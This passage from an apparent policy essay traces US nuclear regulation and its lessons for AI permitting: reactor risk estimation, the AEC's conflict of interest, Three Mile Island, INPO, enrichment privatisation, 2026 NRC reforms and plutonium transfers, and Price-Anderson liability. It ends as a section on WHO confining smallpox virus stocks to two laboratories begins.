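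The likelihood of a severe reactor accident is hard to measure because such accidents are rare and a regulator cannot wait for enough of them to happen. In the late 1960s utilities ordered reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although experience was limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less. The larger cores produced so much heat after shutdown that molten fuel might break through the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, so safety came to depend on emergency cooling. In 1970 and 1971 researchers in Idaho tested this cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the model. The model differed too much from a real reactor to prove that the cooling would fail, but the result surprised the researchers and cast doubt on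 the calculations that had predicted success.

Engineers responded by estimating the chance that each component would fail and combining the estimates. A large study of this kind, directed by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, concluded in 1975 that nuclear accidents posed a very small risk compared with fires or dam failures. The regulator withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. But the method remained in use, and K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that it is central to a licensing route adopted in March 2026, under which applicants use it to classify safety equipment and plan for emergencies. Nuclear regulators can check such estimates against decades of operating records, which any permit scheme for AI models would lack at first.

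### Promoter and regulator in one agency

Congress had told the Atomic Energy Commission to build weapons, encourage a nuclear industry and protect the public from that industry's hazards. The last two duties soon clashed. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison asked to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it burns, on Lake Erie within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's outside safety experts reported that there was too little information to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June, while his staff were still reviewing the application, the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, nevertheless told a House committee that he would attend the groundbreaking in August.

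The Commission refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to the Joint Committee only in confidence. It then granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an advocacy group for advanced reactors, places the groundbreaking during the review, but Walker and Wellock's dates put the permit six days before the planned ceremony. Either account shows a clear conflict of interest. One commissioner who voted for the permit said the Commission would not ordinarily have issued it, and that waiting for proof of safety might delay an important programme. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted. Almost no radioactivity escaped.

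Congress reacted in 1957 by writing the advisory committee into law and requiring it to publish its reports on licence applications. The Joint Committee's staff considered splitting the Commission but advised against it because too few qualified people would want purely regulatory jobs. The same conflict reappeared over emergency cooling. The Commission had diverted money from safety research to the breeder programme, and when the Idaho tests went badly, the Commission tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee.

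The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. Critics of nuclear power wanted a regulator that did not promote the industry, while President Nixon, facing an oil shortage, wanted one that would issue licences faster. From January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed civilian reactors, while a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, handled research and weapons. Congress did not extend the reform to the state's weapons plants. The Department of Energy still regulates safety at most of them, and an independent board that Congress created in 1988 can only make recommendations.

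### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the core. The instruments did not show clearly that the valve was open. Emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced their flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and fewer than 20 curies of iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Studies over two decades found no increase in cancer nearby attributable to the accident.

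President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. In October 1979 the commission concluded that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not made it worse. It attributed the operators' mistakes partly to training that had not prepared them for this kind of failure, confusing written procedures, and the more than one hundred alarms that sounded in the first few minutes.

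The operators had also not been warned about a similar incident at another plant. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators had made the same mistake, though at low power and with no serious damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to send its customers new instructions. The company had not done so by the time of the accident, and the NRC had not passed on the lesson either.

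The Kemeny Commission judged that the NRC, as then organised, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. Splitting up its predecessor had given the NRC a clearer duty, but the agency still concentrated on licensing new plants and on one dramatic accident, the rupture of a large pipe, and paid too little attention to small failures and human error. It had also kept some of its predecessor's promotional habits. The Kemeny Commission argued that the volume of regulations could itself harm safety, because companies came to equate compliance with safety. It recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter and Congress kept the five and strengthened the chairman. The NRC tightened operator training, reviewed control rooms and set up an office to study malfunctions across all plants.

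### How the industry inspects itself

In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly because the Kemeny Commission had called for industry standards and partly because they understood that another bad accident at any plant might close every plant. About every two years INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The team watches people work, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

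INPO has no legal power to close a reactor, so it relies on other kinds of pressure. It tells chief executives their ratings at a private meeting in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and has used the ratings in setting premiums, so a poor one can cost a company money. INPO can also take its criticism to a company's directors. After the shutdown at Peach Bottom, it sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment of the company's management in early 1988. The president resigned and the chairman retired early.

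INPO's openness with its members depends on keeping its reports secret from outsiders. In 1992 a federal appeal court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports from a consumer group, reasoning that companies would stop volunteering such information if the agency released it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the ratings are fair. The industry's results did improve. The average American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980, and less than once a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but stricter NRC rules and the owners' wish to sell more electricity would also have helped to reduce shutdowns.

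Both inspection systems failed at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a cavity through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had built up over several years in which INPO was visiting the plant. The NRC had drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but let it keep running until February 2002. The agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced this decision. A regulator can give too much weight to an industry's costs even when it has no duty to promote that industry.

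### Selling the enrichment business

Control over uranium enrichment limits who can make uranium bombs and most reactor fuel. Congress began privatizing enrichment in 1992 by creating the United States Enrichment Corporation, a state-owned company that leased the government's two plants in Ohio and Kentucky. In July 1998 the government sold the company to investors, raising about $1.9 billion, but kept ownership of the plants.

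The company was also the sole American agent for buying fuel made from 500 tonnes of uranium from Soviet weapons. The United States wanted to get as much of this uranium as possible out of Russia, but a private enricher had reason to prefer selling its own product. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, a former adviser to President Clinton, criticised the company's privatisation on these grounds. The deal was completed in 2013, after repeated disputes over price.

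The plants used an old process that consumed a lot of electricity, and European competitors had more efficient centrifuges. The company stopped enriching in Ohio in 2001 and in Kentucky in 2013, when demand was weak after the Fukushima accident. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged that September as Centrus Energy. The only large commercial plant still enriching uranium in the United States belonged to Urenco, in which the British and Dutch governments each own a third. International agreements bar the use of Urenco's technology for weapons, so the American government had to rely on its stockpile for enriched uranium without that restriction.

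There is no public evidence that bomb material went missing because of the sale. Licensing, guards and limits on enrichment seem to have controlled misuse as well under a private owner as under the state. But the government lost assured supply, which investors had no duty to maintain at a loss. Keeping the company might not have helped, since a state-owned firm would have had the same obsolete plants unless Congress had paid for new ones.

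According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Pushes Orano Project Ike Review to June 2027* (2026), Centrus recently shipped its first new centrifuge to Ohio. Orano, which is majority-owned by the French state, hopes to begin enriching uranium in Tennessee in 2031. Federal licensing can therefore give a foreign government a stake in enrichment, a chokepoint in nuclear technology, even if the American government has none.

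### Did licensing stop construction?

The industry has complained about licensing since the 1960s. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about half while its caseload grew roughly sevenfold, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than eighteen months. One utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". After Three Mile Island, the NRC imposed new requirements on plants already under construction, so owners had to redesign and rebuild parts of them while paying interest.

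The Shoreham plant on Long Island was an extreme case of delay. New York State refused to take part in emergency planning because it thought people could not evacuate the island. The plant cost more than $5 billion and never sold commercial power, although the NRC eventually licensed it for full operation.

Critics of the NRC also point to how few reactors utilities have built since. Between 2012 and 2018 the agency issued combined licences for fourteen reactors at eight sites, but utilities completed only two, at Vogtle in Georgia, about seven years late and at a total cost of more than $30 billion. Most of the other owners never began building. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) relays a count by the American Action Forum, a think tank, that the NRC had approved only two nuclear plants under the previous framework since 1989, but this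 is wrong as a count of approvals.

The NRC's defenders can add that it granted full-power licences to more than forty reactors in the nine years after August 1980, and that utilities had begun cancelling orders before the accident, as growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. Reactor makers had also lost hundreds of millions of dollars in the 1960s by selling plants at fixed prices below cost, which made nuclear power look cheaper than it was. This reply is convincing against the claim that regulators refused to license reactors, but weaker against the claim that they made them too expensive, because investors who expect regulation to make a plant unaffordable will not apply for a licence.

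### The rules in late 2026

President Trump took the industry's side of this argument. His Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025 required the NRC to rewrite its regulations within eighteen months and to decide applications for new reactors within the same period. In March 2026 officials said they were on course to meet the 23 November deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). But the agency did not publish its biggest proposal, a 553-page revision of reactor licensing, until the summer (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026).

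Several narrower changes were final by then. For hearings announced from 3 December, judges must finish within six, twelve or eighteen months, depending on the case's complexity. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that hearings will start soon after the judges accept an objection, without waiting for the staff's technical review. This saves time, but objectors may have to argue before they have seen the staff's conclusions. The NRC dropped a plan to stop non-lawyers from representing organisations.

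The agency is also narrowing the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose warning about the Lake Erie breeder led Congress to protect the committee in 1957. Under a rule published on 17 November, the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, no longer receive licence renewals automatically and stop its regular reviews of safety research. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the rule takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December. The committee's chairman said the rule reflected the committee's mission.

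A more fundamental change is that the Energy Department now approves some new designs first. In August 2025 it chose eleven reactor projects to test under its own authorization instead of an NRC licence. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counts seven new small reactor designs that had achieved a chain reaction by September 2026, five of them through the department's pilot programmes. These were physics tests, and none had yet shown sustained power. A rule the NRC finalised in October lets companies reuse data from such federal tests when they apply for a commercial licence.

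This partly reunites promotion and regulation, which Congress separated in 1974, because the Energy Department promotes the reactors it authorizes. The NRC replies, in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, that it will still review every commercial design independently and has not lowered its standards. Whether it can do so depends on its staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs.

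### State plutonium for private firms

The Trump administration also wants to give companies plutonium made for weapons. *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that the Department of Energy invited applications for up to 19 tonnes in October 2025. In May 2026 the department selected five firms for advanced negotiations, including Oklo, a reactor company formerly chaired by Sam Altman. The department says the plan would turn a costly waste liability into an energy asset. New reactor designs need uranium enriched to a higher level than ordinary reactors use, and Oklo's head calls the plutonium a "bridge fuel" until American enrichment plants can supply that uranium.

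Two privately owned plants, in Virginia and Tennessee, already hold weapons-usable highly enriched uranium under NRC licences to make fuel for the Navy, so private custody of such material would not be new. But the planned transfer of plutonium is strikingly large. Opponents put it at 19.7 tonnes, enough for more than 3,000 bombs at six kilograms each, the amount used at Nagasaki.

Nilsen (2026), in *The Trump administration is working on a deal to give weapons-grade plutonium*, reports that three Democratic legislators object that the transfer would make theft more likely and weaken American efforts to discourage other countries from using plutonium as fuel. Cost is another objection. In 2018 the first Trump administration cancelled a state plant for turning surplus plutonium into fuel, when its expected cost had reached almost $48 billion, according to Investor.bg's *САЩ ще дават плутоний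 от ядрени оръжия за гориво на нови АЕЦ*. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists doubts that private firms could manage such work. He favours burying the plutonium, as the Biden administration had planned. On 8 September 2026 environmental groups demanded a public review of the transfer, which was still a plan according to nuclear-news' *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026).

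## 1957 to 2026: limited liability for nuclear accidents under Price-Anderson

Licensing allowed companies to own reactors but left open who would pay if a reactor contaminated a city. The question had not come up under the state monopoly, because the government owned the large reactors and bore its own losses. The 1954 Act moved the burden to private firms. A company that borrowed government fuel had to agree that the government would owe nothing for any damage the fuel caused. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1997) credits Francis McCune of General Electric with the first warning. In 1954 McCune told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that an accident could cost more than the assets of any contractor or insurance company.

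Insurers price most risks from records of past losses, and nobody had such records for power reactors. By March 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission had cleared ten insurance executives to study its data. They reported in June that a catastrophe was unlikely but could be worse than anything known in industry. By May 1956 insurers had organised three syndicates to spread each risk over many companies, so that none would bear a ruinous share. Together the syndicates could offer about $60 million to $65 million of cover for each plant, whereas no other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million.

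Utilities wanted more coverage than insurers would sell. In 1955 the president of Consolidated Edison said that the lack of insurance would not delay his company's reactor. By March 1956 he was willing to build it but not to fuel it until someone solved the insurance problem, and other utilities would not even start building. Representative Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, remarked that companies which had campaigned to enter the field were now putting "their big toe in the water" and asking for an incentive. His suspicion was reasonable, since a company hoping for public money has reason to exaggerate its fears. The insurers' caution is better evidence that the risk was hard to cover, because they gave up premiums by refusing to sell more.

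### The Brookhaven study

The Joint Committee wanted to know how bad an accident could be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory did the calculation, and the Atomic Energy Commission published the results in March 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740. The scientists assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about thirty miles from a city of a million people. In their worst case, about 3,400 people would die, 43,000 would be injured, and property damage would reach $7 billion, mostly from contaminated land. The insurers' $60 million would have covered less than one per cent of that damage.

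In the worst case, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the reactor would suddenly lose its coolant, and the emergency cooling and the containment would both fail. Half of the reactor's radioactive fission products would then escape, and the weather would carry them towards people. In the mildest case the scientists considered, nobody died and the damage came to about half a million dollars.

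WASH-740 had no good way to calculate how likely such accidents were, so it relied on expert estimates. The experts who answered put the yearly chance of a large release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion for each reactor. Others refused to give a number because they thought any number would be meaningless. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* criticises the lack of a proper calculation of probability. The criticism is fair, but WASH-740 admitted the problem, and Time described the study as full of careful qualifications.

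The damage figures were uncertain too. In June 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission had told Congress that a complete release from a plant generating 100 megawatts of electricity would do between $130 million and $600 million of damage. By the Commission's rule of thumb, the reactor in Brookhaven's study would have generated about 125 megawatts, yet its worst case was more than ten times as costly. When Brookhaven's scientists redid the calculation in 1964 and 1965 for the larger reactors utilities were planning, they estimated up to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage. The Commission did not release those results until 1973.

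### The bargain of 1957

Congress began writing the law before it had the Brookhaven figures. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission asked for an unlimited indemnity, arguing that no particular ceiling had a sound basis. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, who had once run an insurance agency, doubted that Congress would sign "a blank check". According to Mazuzan, James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. The early damage estimates helped Anderson defend the figure, and Congress kept it after Brookhaven's scientists reported a worst case of $7 billion.

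Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act, named after Anderson and Representative Melvin Price, on 2 September 1957. The owner of a large reactor had to buy as much liability insurance as the market offered, which was then $60 million. The government would pay the next $500 million of damages. The act capped liability at the total, $560 million. If claims came to more, a court would divide the money among the victims, who could recover the rest only if Congress voted to pay it.

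The insurance and the indemnity covered anyone who might be legally responsible, including the reactor's designer and the maker of a faulty pump. Otherwise every supplier would have needed its own cover. In return for the indemnity, the owner paid the government $30 a year for each megawatt of heat. For Brookhaven's reactor, the fee would have been $15,000 a year for $500 million of protection. At that price, the government would break even if it had to pay the full sum once in about 33,000 years.

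The cap was less than a tenth of Brookhaven's estimate of property damage, as the anti-nuclear group WISE International points out. WISE also writes that the Atomic Energy Commission used the study to rush the law through in six months, but Anderson had already introduced the bill in May 1956. It stalled that summer because Democrats had tied it to their plan for government-built reactors.

Holifield supported that plan and dissented from the indemnity. He thought cheap protection would encourage companies to take undue risks. In his view, if hard-headed insurers would not cover a reactor in full, reactors belonged on isolated government sites under government supervision. He saw uninsurable losses as a reason for state operation, but Congress responded to them by leaving the reactors in private hands and having the state share the losses.

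### From public money to a pool of operators

Under the original law, a victim might still have had to prove in a state court that the operator had been negligent, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a wrecked reactor. In 1966 Congress required operators to waive most of their legal defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a severe radioactive release declared as such by the regulator. Victims would then have to show that the accident had harmed them, but not that anyone was at fault, a standard known as strict liability. The regulator decided that the accident at Three Mile Island did not qualify as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

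In 1975 Congress began replacing public money with the industry's own. It created retrospective premiums of up to $5 million per reactor, which every reactor owner would pay, but only after an accident at one of the country's reactors. As utilities opened more plants, the pool grew and the government's share shrank. In November 1982 the number of reactors reached eighty. Their $400 million, added to the $160 million of private insurance then available, covered the full $560 million liability cap, so the government no longer owed anything for an accident at a large reactor. Congress also promised in 1975 to review any accident whose damages exceeded the cap and do whatever was needed to protect the public.

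By the late 1980s the total had risen slowly to about $715 million. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021) reports that Congress raised it to about $7.3 billion in 1988, mainly by increasing the charge on each reactor to $63 million. Congress also linked that charge to inflation, made the law cover the cost of precautionary evacuations, and gave federal courts jurisdiction over the claims. In 2005 Congress raised the charge again and extended the law to the end of 2025.

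These extensions concern new reactors. A reactor that already has cover keeps it for as long as it operates, even if Congress lets the law expire, as it did for several months in 2002 and 2003 and again from the end of 2003 until August 2005. No utility abandoned a reactor project because of these gaps, but no utility had ordered a reactor for decades, so the gaps are weak evidence about whether the industry needs the law.

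The Further Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024 (Public Law 118-47), which President Biden signed on 23 March 2024, gave Price-Anderson its latest extension, of forty years to 31 December 2065. Morgan Lewis describes the amendment as a change from 2025 to 2065 in section 170 of the Atomic Energy Act. Mondaq's *Congress Reauthorizing Price-Anderson Act Is Vote of Confidence for Nuclear* (2024) incorrectly gives the end date as 31 December 2061. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021), the NRC had recommended an extension of only ten years because companies were about to deploy new kinds of reactor.

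### The Duke Power case

In the 1970s, people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas asked a court to strike down the $560 million cap on liability. A federal judge ruled for them in 1977. He found that the cap bore no rational relation to the possible losses, that it encouraged carelessness, and that Congress had made people near the plants bear losses for everyone else's benefit.

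The Supreme Court reversed his decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six justices, treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which courts uphold unless Congress has acted arbitrarily or irrationally. He found that encouraging private companies to build nuclear plants was a legitimate aim, and that the evidence showed they might not have done so without the cap. The neighbours could hardly dispute this, because to establish their right to sue they had argued that Duke would not have built the plants without the Act.

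Burger conceded that any ceiling would be arbitrary in one sense, because nobody knew enough to calculate the right one. He accepted this because experts considered losses above $560 million very unlikely and Congress had promised to act if they occurred. He also rejected the judge's argument that the cap would encourage carelessness, because the Act did not loosen the licensing rules and a utility that caused a large accident would lose its own plant and perhaps go bankrupt.

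The neighbours had also lost the right to sue for everything an accident cost them. Burger doubted that the Constitution required Congress to give them anything in exchange, but found that Congress had. They would have an assured fund and would not need to prove fault, whereas an ordinary lawsuit might end with a judgment against a company that could not pay it. The other three justices would have dismissed the case without deciding whether the cap was constitutional.

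This reasoning shows that Congress was allowed to choose the cap, which is an easy standard to meet. It also depends heavily on the promise of further help, but no Congress can force a later one to provide the money.

### Who would pay for a $30 billion accident

The present scheme has two layers. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025, the owners of each site buy $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceed that, every owner owes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. The pool contains 95 reactors, 94 of them operating and one a closed unit at San Onofre in California. The two layers together hold:

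$500 million + (95 × $158.0 million) = $15.5 billion

The NRC nevertheless describes a pool of more than $16 billion because it includes a five per cent surcharge, which owners must pay if a court finds that claims may exceed the first two sums. The surcharge is about $7.9 million per reactor and adds $0.75 billion in total. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives totals of $15.5 billion without the surcharge and $16.3 billion with it. Older publications give smaller amounts because the main charge on each reactor rises with inflation. The Congressional Research Service (2018) reported a charge of $121.3 million on each of 102 reactors, or about $12.4 billion before insurance.

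Suppose that an accident at a plant with one reactor does $30 billion of damage to the public.

| Who pays | Calculation | Amount | Share of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers of the damaged plant | One site policy | $0.50 billion | 1.7% |
| Owners of all 95 reactors | 95 × $158.0 million | $15.01 billion | 50.0% |
| The same owners, through the surcharge | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion | 2.5% |
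| Nobody, unless Congress acts | The remainder | $13.74 billion | 45.8% |

If the operator at fault owns only the damaged reactor, it pays $165.9 million into the pool, or about 0.55 per cent of the damage. Other owners pay the same amount for each of their reactors, however well they run them, so a company with twenty reactors would owe $3.3 billion even if none of them was involved. Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining $13.7 billion, and the Act does not specify where the money should come from.

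Victims could also wait years for compensation, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor. At that rate, the pool would bring in about $2.3 billion a year and take almost seven years to collect in full. Once payments exceed fifteen per cent of the pool, a federal court has to approve a plan for deciding whose claims come first.

The operator at fault would have other losses, including its ruined reactor, which Price-Anderson does not cover. Since Three Mile Island, the NRC has separately required every site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and decontaminating the plant.

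### Where the government still indemnifies

The 1957 arrangement still applies to reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts of electricity. Their owners buy at most $74 million of insurance and stay out of the pool. The government pays further damages up to a total of $560 million, the same sum as in 1957, although prices have risen more than tenfold since. According to the Congressional Research Service, one insurance policy would cover a whole plant designed by the American company NuScale, with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Many of the new designs that companies hope to license are small, so public indemnity could become more common.

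The government also indemnifies the companies and universities that run its own nuclear sites. This indemnity has been capped at $16.6 billion since 2023, and the Energy Department ultimately pays all of it. Brown, who wrote his history for a group of these contractors, records that before the 1988 renewal Congress considered excluding gross negligence and wilful misconduct but decided against it. Congress relied on penalties instead. The department can fine a contractor for breaking safety rules, and employees who knowingly break them can be prosecuted. But a nonprofit contractor's fines cannot exceed its management fee.

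Contractors told Congress that they would not work for the department without this protection. Brown lists the department's alternatives as using federal employees or hiring less competent firms with too little money to be worth suing. In one of the few large cases, the department paid a settlement of about $78 million to neighbours of the Fernald uranium plant in Ohio. State ownership therefore leaves the problem of uninsurable losses unsolved, and taxpayers bear those losses from the first dollar.

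### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

No American accident has used up even the first layer of coverage. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island produced the most claims. When the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, insurers advanced them money for living expenses. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the litigation ended in 2003, insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million available when the accident happened.

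The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* describes the Act as beneficial to the public at minimal cost to the taxpayer. This is accurate for payments so far, but it does not show whether the fund is large enough, because an accident that would exhaust it is expected to be rare.

The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agency calculates that liability for a similar accident at one American site would be limited to $47.8 billion, because each damaged reactor would draw on the pool separately. If the damage matched Fukushima's, about $42 billion would be left for Congress to address.

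*Nuclear industry critics take aim at liability cap extension* (Frazin, 2024) quotes Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who cites a figure of around $200 billion for Fukushima and expects a shortfall of tens or even hundreds of billions. The Japanese government's estimates of that size include the cost of dismantling the reactors, which Price-Anderson would not cover. The lower figure is therefore the better comparison, though it is still nearly twice the American limit.

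### How large the subsidy is

Without a cap on their liability, reactor owners would have to pay for more insurance or carry more risk. The saving is a subsidy, although the government makes no direct payment. In principle, its yearly value for one reactor is the chance of an accident that exceeds the cap, multiplied by the average loss above the cap. If accidents causing $90 billion of damage happened once in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and the cap were $16.3 billion, the subsidy would be about $7.4 million per reactor per year. If they happened once in a million years, it would be about $74,000. Such accidents are too rare for anyone to know which frequency is closer to the true one.

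Economists have tried to use the prices that insurers charge to estimate how much the liability cap subsidizes nuclear power. In 2025 a site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for its $500 million policy. At that price the insurers would break even if they paid out in full once every 450 years or so, ignoring their expenses and smaller claims. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990), Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell used such premiums to infer how likely insurers thought different losses were, then extrapolated to losses above the cap. They estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year under the 1988 rules. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes found a flaw in the method in 1998 and reduced the estimate to about $2.3 million.

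The Congressional Budget Office (2008), in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*, estimated the subsidy at only about $600,000, less than one per cent of the cost of power from a new plant. All these estimates are limited because an insurer that can lose at most $500 million has no need to work out the chance of a $50 billion loss, so its premiums contain little information about the accidents that matter most for the subsidy.

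A small expected subsidy is also compatible with the industry's claim that it could not have started without the law, because investors may refuse to risk losing their whole company even when the chance is tiny. But the insurers of 1955 expected to offer more as they gained experience, and after nearly seventy years of operating reactors, the worst accidents are still not an ordinary insurable risk. The $60 million they offered in 1957 would be worth roughly $700 million today, which is more than the $500 million they now provide.

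### Whether the cap makes operators careless

People who do not bear the full cost of an accident have less reason to prevent it, a problem economists call moral hazard. Lyman told Frazin that removing the cap would give developers a strong incentive to add features that clearly reduce accident risk. Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, considered a severe accident unlikely but noted that more than twenty American reactors shared Fukushima's design. Craig Piercy, head of the American Nuclear Society, responded by citing the industry's safety record and warned that repeal would make electricity more expensive.

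*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), which treats nuclear power as a successful precedent, offers a better reply than the safety record to the objection that a liability cap makes companies less careful. It argues that a company can never lose more than it owns, so bankruptcy caps its liability even where the law does not. A legal cap set well above the company's wealth, combined with compulsory insurance, should therefore leave victims better off without making the company less careful.

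That works as a defence of the $16.3 billion total, which exceeds what many reactor owners could pay, but it works less well for the share that falls on the operator at fault. Without Price-Anderson, a company worth $5 billion that owns one reactor would lose everything in a $30 billion accident, and the victims would get about $5 billion plus any insurance. Under the Act, the victims would get $16.3 billion, but the company would owe the pool only $165.9 million. The Act therefore helps victims but makes the company's legal liability a much weaker deterrent. Any remaining incentive to prevent an accident has to come from elsewhere, such as the loss of the plant, which Burger stressed in *Duke Power*.

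Other reactor operators are one possible source of pressure for safety, because each would have to help pay for another's accident. But the dates suggest that this shared liability did not lead to INPO, the industry's own inspection body. The liability pool existed from 1975, and the utilities founded INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident. Every reactor owner already stood to pay for an accident there, yet nobody had passed on the lesson of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

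This is partly because the charge was then only $5 million per reactor, and even today's charge by itself gives operators little reason to police one another. If the chance of an accident large enough to exhaust the pool were one in 100,000 per reactor per year, the other 94 reactors would impose an expected cost of about $156,000 a year on each owner. A large reactor sells about $300 million of electricity a year, and its owner could lose all of that revenue if an accident elsewhere led the government to close every plant. Fear of a general shutdown was probably the stronger reason, and operators would have that fear even without Price-Anderson.

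The other source is the insurers. American Nuclear Insurers, the syndicate that now sells all the liability cover, regularly sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and gives the owners its reports and recommendations. Trout argues that a single syndicate can do this better than competing firms, which hesitate to pay for safety research that their rivals can use or to impose demands that may drive customers away. Reactor owners have to buy insurance and can't get it elsewhere. The argument is plausible, and as early as 1955 insurance executives told the Atomic Energy Commission that stringent safety standards and an expert safety committee had to come before any licence. But the syndicate's own exposure ends at $500 million, so it has no financial reason of its own to concentrate on the worst accidents, which could cost far more.

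Japan provides a rough test of liability without a cap, because its law has made reactor operators liable without limit and without proof of fault since 1961. In 2008 engineers at Tepco, the company that owned the Fukushima plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach more than 15 metres, far above the plant's defences. The company asked for further studies and had not raised the defences when a tsunami struck in 2011. Unlimited liability did not make its managers careful enough, perhaps because they thought such a wave too unlikely, or because they expected the government to rescue the company. The government did rescue it. It lent Tepco money to compensate victims, recovered part of this from other utilities, and took majority control in July 2012 for one trillion yen.

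## 1976 to 2026: smallpox virus stocks confined to two state laboratories

Smallpox passes from person to person and could reach any country, whereas a reactor accident does most of its damage in one region. In the twentieth century, smallpox killed about 300 million people according to *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026), and at least 400 million according to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* (Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, 2022). The severe form killed roughly three in ten patients, and each patient infected about five other people on average. The World Health Organization (WHO) led the vaccination campaign that ended the disease. After the last natural case, in Somalia in October 1977, the only known source of new infections was the smallpox (variola) virus kept in laboratories.

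### Surrender by request

Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov count 75 laboratories with variola virus in 1975. Breman (2021), in *Smallpox*, gives a starting total of 76. WHO was still compiling its register of holders in those years, so the two totals may come from different dates. The number fell to six by May 1980 and to two by 1984. The last two were the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a US government agency in Atlanta, and a Soviet state institute in Moscow.

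WHO got smallpox virus stocks confined to two state laboratories without a treaty. In 1976 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, asked governments to help register every laboratory that held the virus. In 1977 it urged them to leave stocks only with WHO-approved centres that worked under strict containment. These resolutions were recommendations, and WHO could not search buildings, seize stocks or fine anyone who kept them. According to Moss and Smith's *Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication* (2021), the commission that certified eradication then asked all other laboratories to destroy their stocks or send them to an approved centre.

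Governments had their own reason to cooperate, because they wanted to stop vaccinating. The vaccine cost money and killed about one in a million first-time recipients. They could stop safely only if laboratories were unlikely to start a new epidemic, and the danger from a careless laboratory would grow as immunity faded. But WHO had to rely on each laboratory's own account of what it had destroyed.

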